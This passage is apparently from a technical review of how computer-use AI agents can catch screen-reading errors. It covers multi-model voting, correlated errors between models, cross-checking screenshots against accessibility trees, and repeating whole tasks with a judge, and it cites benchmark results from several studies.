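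A majority vote still helped with text, reaching 85.7% compared with 82.9% for the best single model. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy gave 85.9% with all 17 models and 85.1% with only the best one from each family, so the other nine models added only 0.8 percentage points. On GQA, which tests reasoning about the contents of pictures, the majority vote scored 63.7%, slightly worse than the best single model at 64.3%.

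When models vote, weak ones can outvote a strong one. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the weighted vote was wrong. To address this, Tong and colleagues propose asking each model the same question several times and using the answer from the most consistent model. They report that this beat both majority voting and the best single model. The method would need to be tested separately on screens, since a model can consistently misread a blurred digit.

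*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for mixed groups of models. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, it found low error correlations between models with different architectures and high ones between models with the same architecture. In both papers, closely related models make poor second readers, but the papers differ on how much an unrelated model helps.

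Research on text tasks suggests that the choice of second model matters a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. This measure is useful for an agent that stops when its readings disagree, because only identical mistakes get through. In the example with 10% errors, the share would be about 5% for independent readers and 36% for readers that share half their errors. Across four pairs of models answering difficult science questions, it ranged from 2% to 47%.

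Two other text-only studies found that models share many of their mistakes. When models answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of questions at least one model answered correctly. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options, which makes identical mistakes more likely than in free text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. If the same is true of screen reading, a second model will catch a smaller share of mistakes as agents improve.

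There is less direct evidence from screens. In *GUI-Primitives*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) tested 19 models on 994 instructions that identify an element by its position, such as "to the right of Save" or "inside the Layers panel". No model hit more than 32% of the targets, and every model scored below 50% on four of the seven kinds of relation. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's services all shrank large screenshots for the models in this test, which may be a common cause of errors. But weakness in the same areas doesn't prove that models fail on the same items. Even if their errors were independent, two models that each miss 70% of the targets would be expected to both miss 49% of them.

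Kumar and colleagues released the individual clicks from their tests of seven models on the same screenshots, so shared errors can be measured properly. On OSWorld-G, GPT-5.4 missed 33.3% of the targets and POINTS-GUI-G-8B missed 34.1%. The two models would both miss 11.4% of the targets if their errors were independent, and 33.3% if POINTS-GUI-G-8B missed every target that GPT-5.4 missed. Anyone with these clicks could calculate the actual figure and how often both models clicked the same wrong element.

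### Adding the accessibility tree

The accessibility tree supplies names and values as text, so it differs more from a screenshot than another model's reading does. It can also record whether a control is enabled, selected, expanded or focused, which a screenshot may show only as a slight change of shade. For the "Create badge" button, the tree might list the role "button", the state "enabled" and an action that presses the button without a mouse click.

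Knowing where the elements are could prevent many misses. When Jahin and Parvez marked the two candidate elements on the screenshot, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%. The 87% is an upper limit, since the marks reduced the screen to two choices, while a tree may list hundreds of elements.

Trees have gaps, however. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) lists custom-drawn canvases, remote desktops, media timelines and image-only buttons. In the video editor CapCut, for example, the tree includes the menus and dialogs, but an agent has to find the timeline and its trim handles by sight. Existing entries can also be out of date, lack a name, or offer an action that doesn't reliably work.

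*UFO2* (2025), a system for Windows, collects the visible and enabled controls from the accessibility tree, adds those that a visual detector finds in the screenshot, and removes duplicates where two boxes overlap. This makes the list of controls more complete, but the system doesn't use agreement or disagreement between the two sources to judge whether a reading is correct.

TACTILE, a set of tools that works mainly on macOS, ranks the sources an agent can use to read the screen. The agent uses the accessibility tree when it can, then text recognized in the screenshot, and finally the screenshot itself. If recognized text overlaps a button from the tree, the software can combine them into one entry. After an action, it checks the screen again for evidence of the expected change.

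Liu and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's Codex completed desktop tasks within 100 steps:

| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with TACTILE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Useful accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Missing or unreliable accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% |

The percentages are consistent with about 150 tasks, 36 of them with poor accessibility data. If so, the gain on those 36 was only two tasks, too few to show that TACTILE helps there. The overall gain of 13 tasks is more convincing, but it may come partly from pressing buttons directly or checking results, not just from better reading.

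They also tested four agents on 96 tasks, and success rose by 2 to 11 points with TACTILE. But for each task with TACTILE, they counted the best of three results, one of which came from a run without the tools. The score could therefore never fall below the baseline, and it would probably have risen even if the tools had done nothing.

Each extra reading takes little time but can add a lot of text. In a recorded Zoom task, reading the tree took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds, and the number of elements grew from 52 to more than 400 when the scheduling dialog opened. TACTILE gives the model a shortened list, which saves space but can omit the element the model needs.

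### When the screenshot and the tree disagree

A ranking of sources determines which one the agent tries first, but it is a poor way to settle a contradiction, because either source can be wrong. Liu and colleagues leave stronger consistency checks to future work. The responses below follow from the known weaknesses of each source and still need testing:

| Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Possible explanation | Reasonable response |
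|---|---|---|---|
| "Create badge" looks grey | The button is enabled | The page has just changed, or grey is its normal color | Capture both again, and click only if a mistake would be harmless |
| No "Create badge" in view | The button is listed | It is further down, behind a dialog or no longer there | Scroll or close the dialog before pressing it |
| A button is visible | Nothing is listed at that place | The application draws its own controls | Use the screenshot and check the effect |
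| The name looks like "Mina" | The value is "Mira" | The model misread the field, or the tree is out of date | Enlarge the field, and ask before submitting if the difference remains |

When the tree and the screenshot disagree, the agent should capture both again before deciding which is wrong. Reading the tree takes time, so the two may describe different moments, and on a page that changes quickly the disagreement may only mean that one of them is out of date. If the difference persists, its importance depends on the next action. An agent can scroll past an icon that has no name in the tree, but it shouldn't send money while the two sources show different account numbers.

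Agreement between the two sources is stronger evidence than agreement between two readings of one picture, but both sources depend on the same application. After a login expires, for example, both can still show an active "Submit" button. The same model also interprets both, so it can misunderstand the word "Archive" in either one.

### Running the whole task several times

An agent can also repeat an entire task and choose among the results. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) does this with Agent S3 and a model called the Behavior Judge, which compares written accounts of each run. An earlier version of the method was called "behavior best-of-N", where N is the number of runs.

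| Agent S3 with | OSWorld success, one run | Best of ten, chosen by the Behavior Judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 72.6% |

Ten runs help little without a good judge. When WebJudge chose among the GPT-5 Mini runs instead, the success rate was 50.4%, barely higher than for a single run. Scout's results on terminal tasks similarly depended on the verifier.

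Some failures also recur in every run. In the separate OSWorld experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 with Agent S3 failed all ten attempts at about 22% of the tasks, so no judge could have picked a successful run for those tasks. Mixing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the best result by 2.7 points, perhaps because the two models fail on somewhat different tasks.

This form of redundancy takes more model calls and computer time than any other described here. One run of Agent S3 takes about 35 model calls and 15 minutes, so ten runs take about 350 calls and two and a half hours of computer time, not counting the judge. The runs can happen in parallel if each has its own copy of the software.

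The Behavior Judge raises accuracy by selecting one run, but the discarded runs could also help detect errors. Suppose an agent prepares the trophy order in three separate copies and stops before submitting. If two orders contain ten trophies and one contains nine, a person can check the document before anything is bought. But if all three runs miscount the categories as nine, the orders match and the mistake goes undetected.
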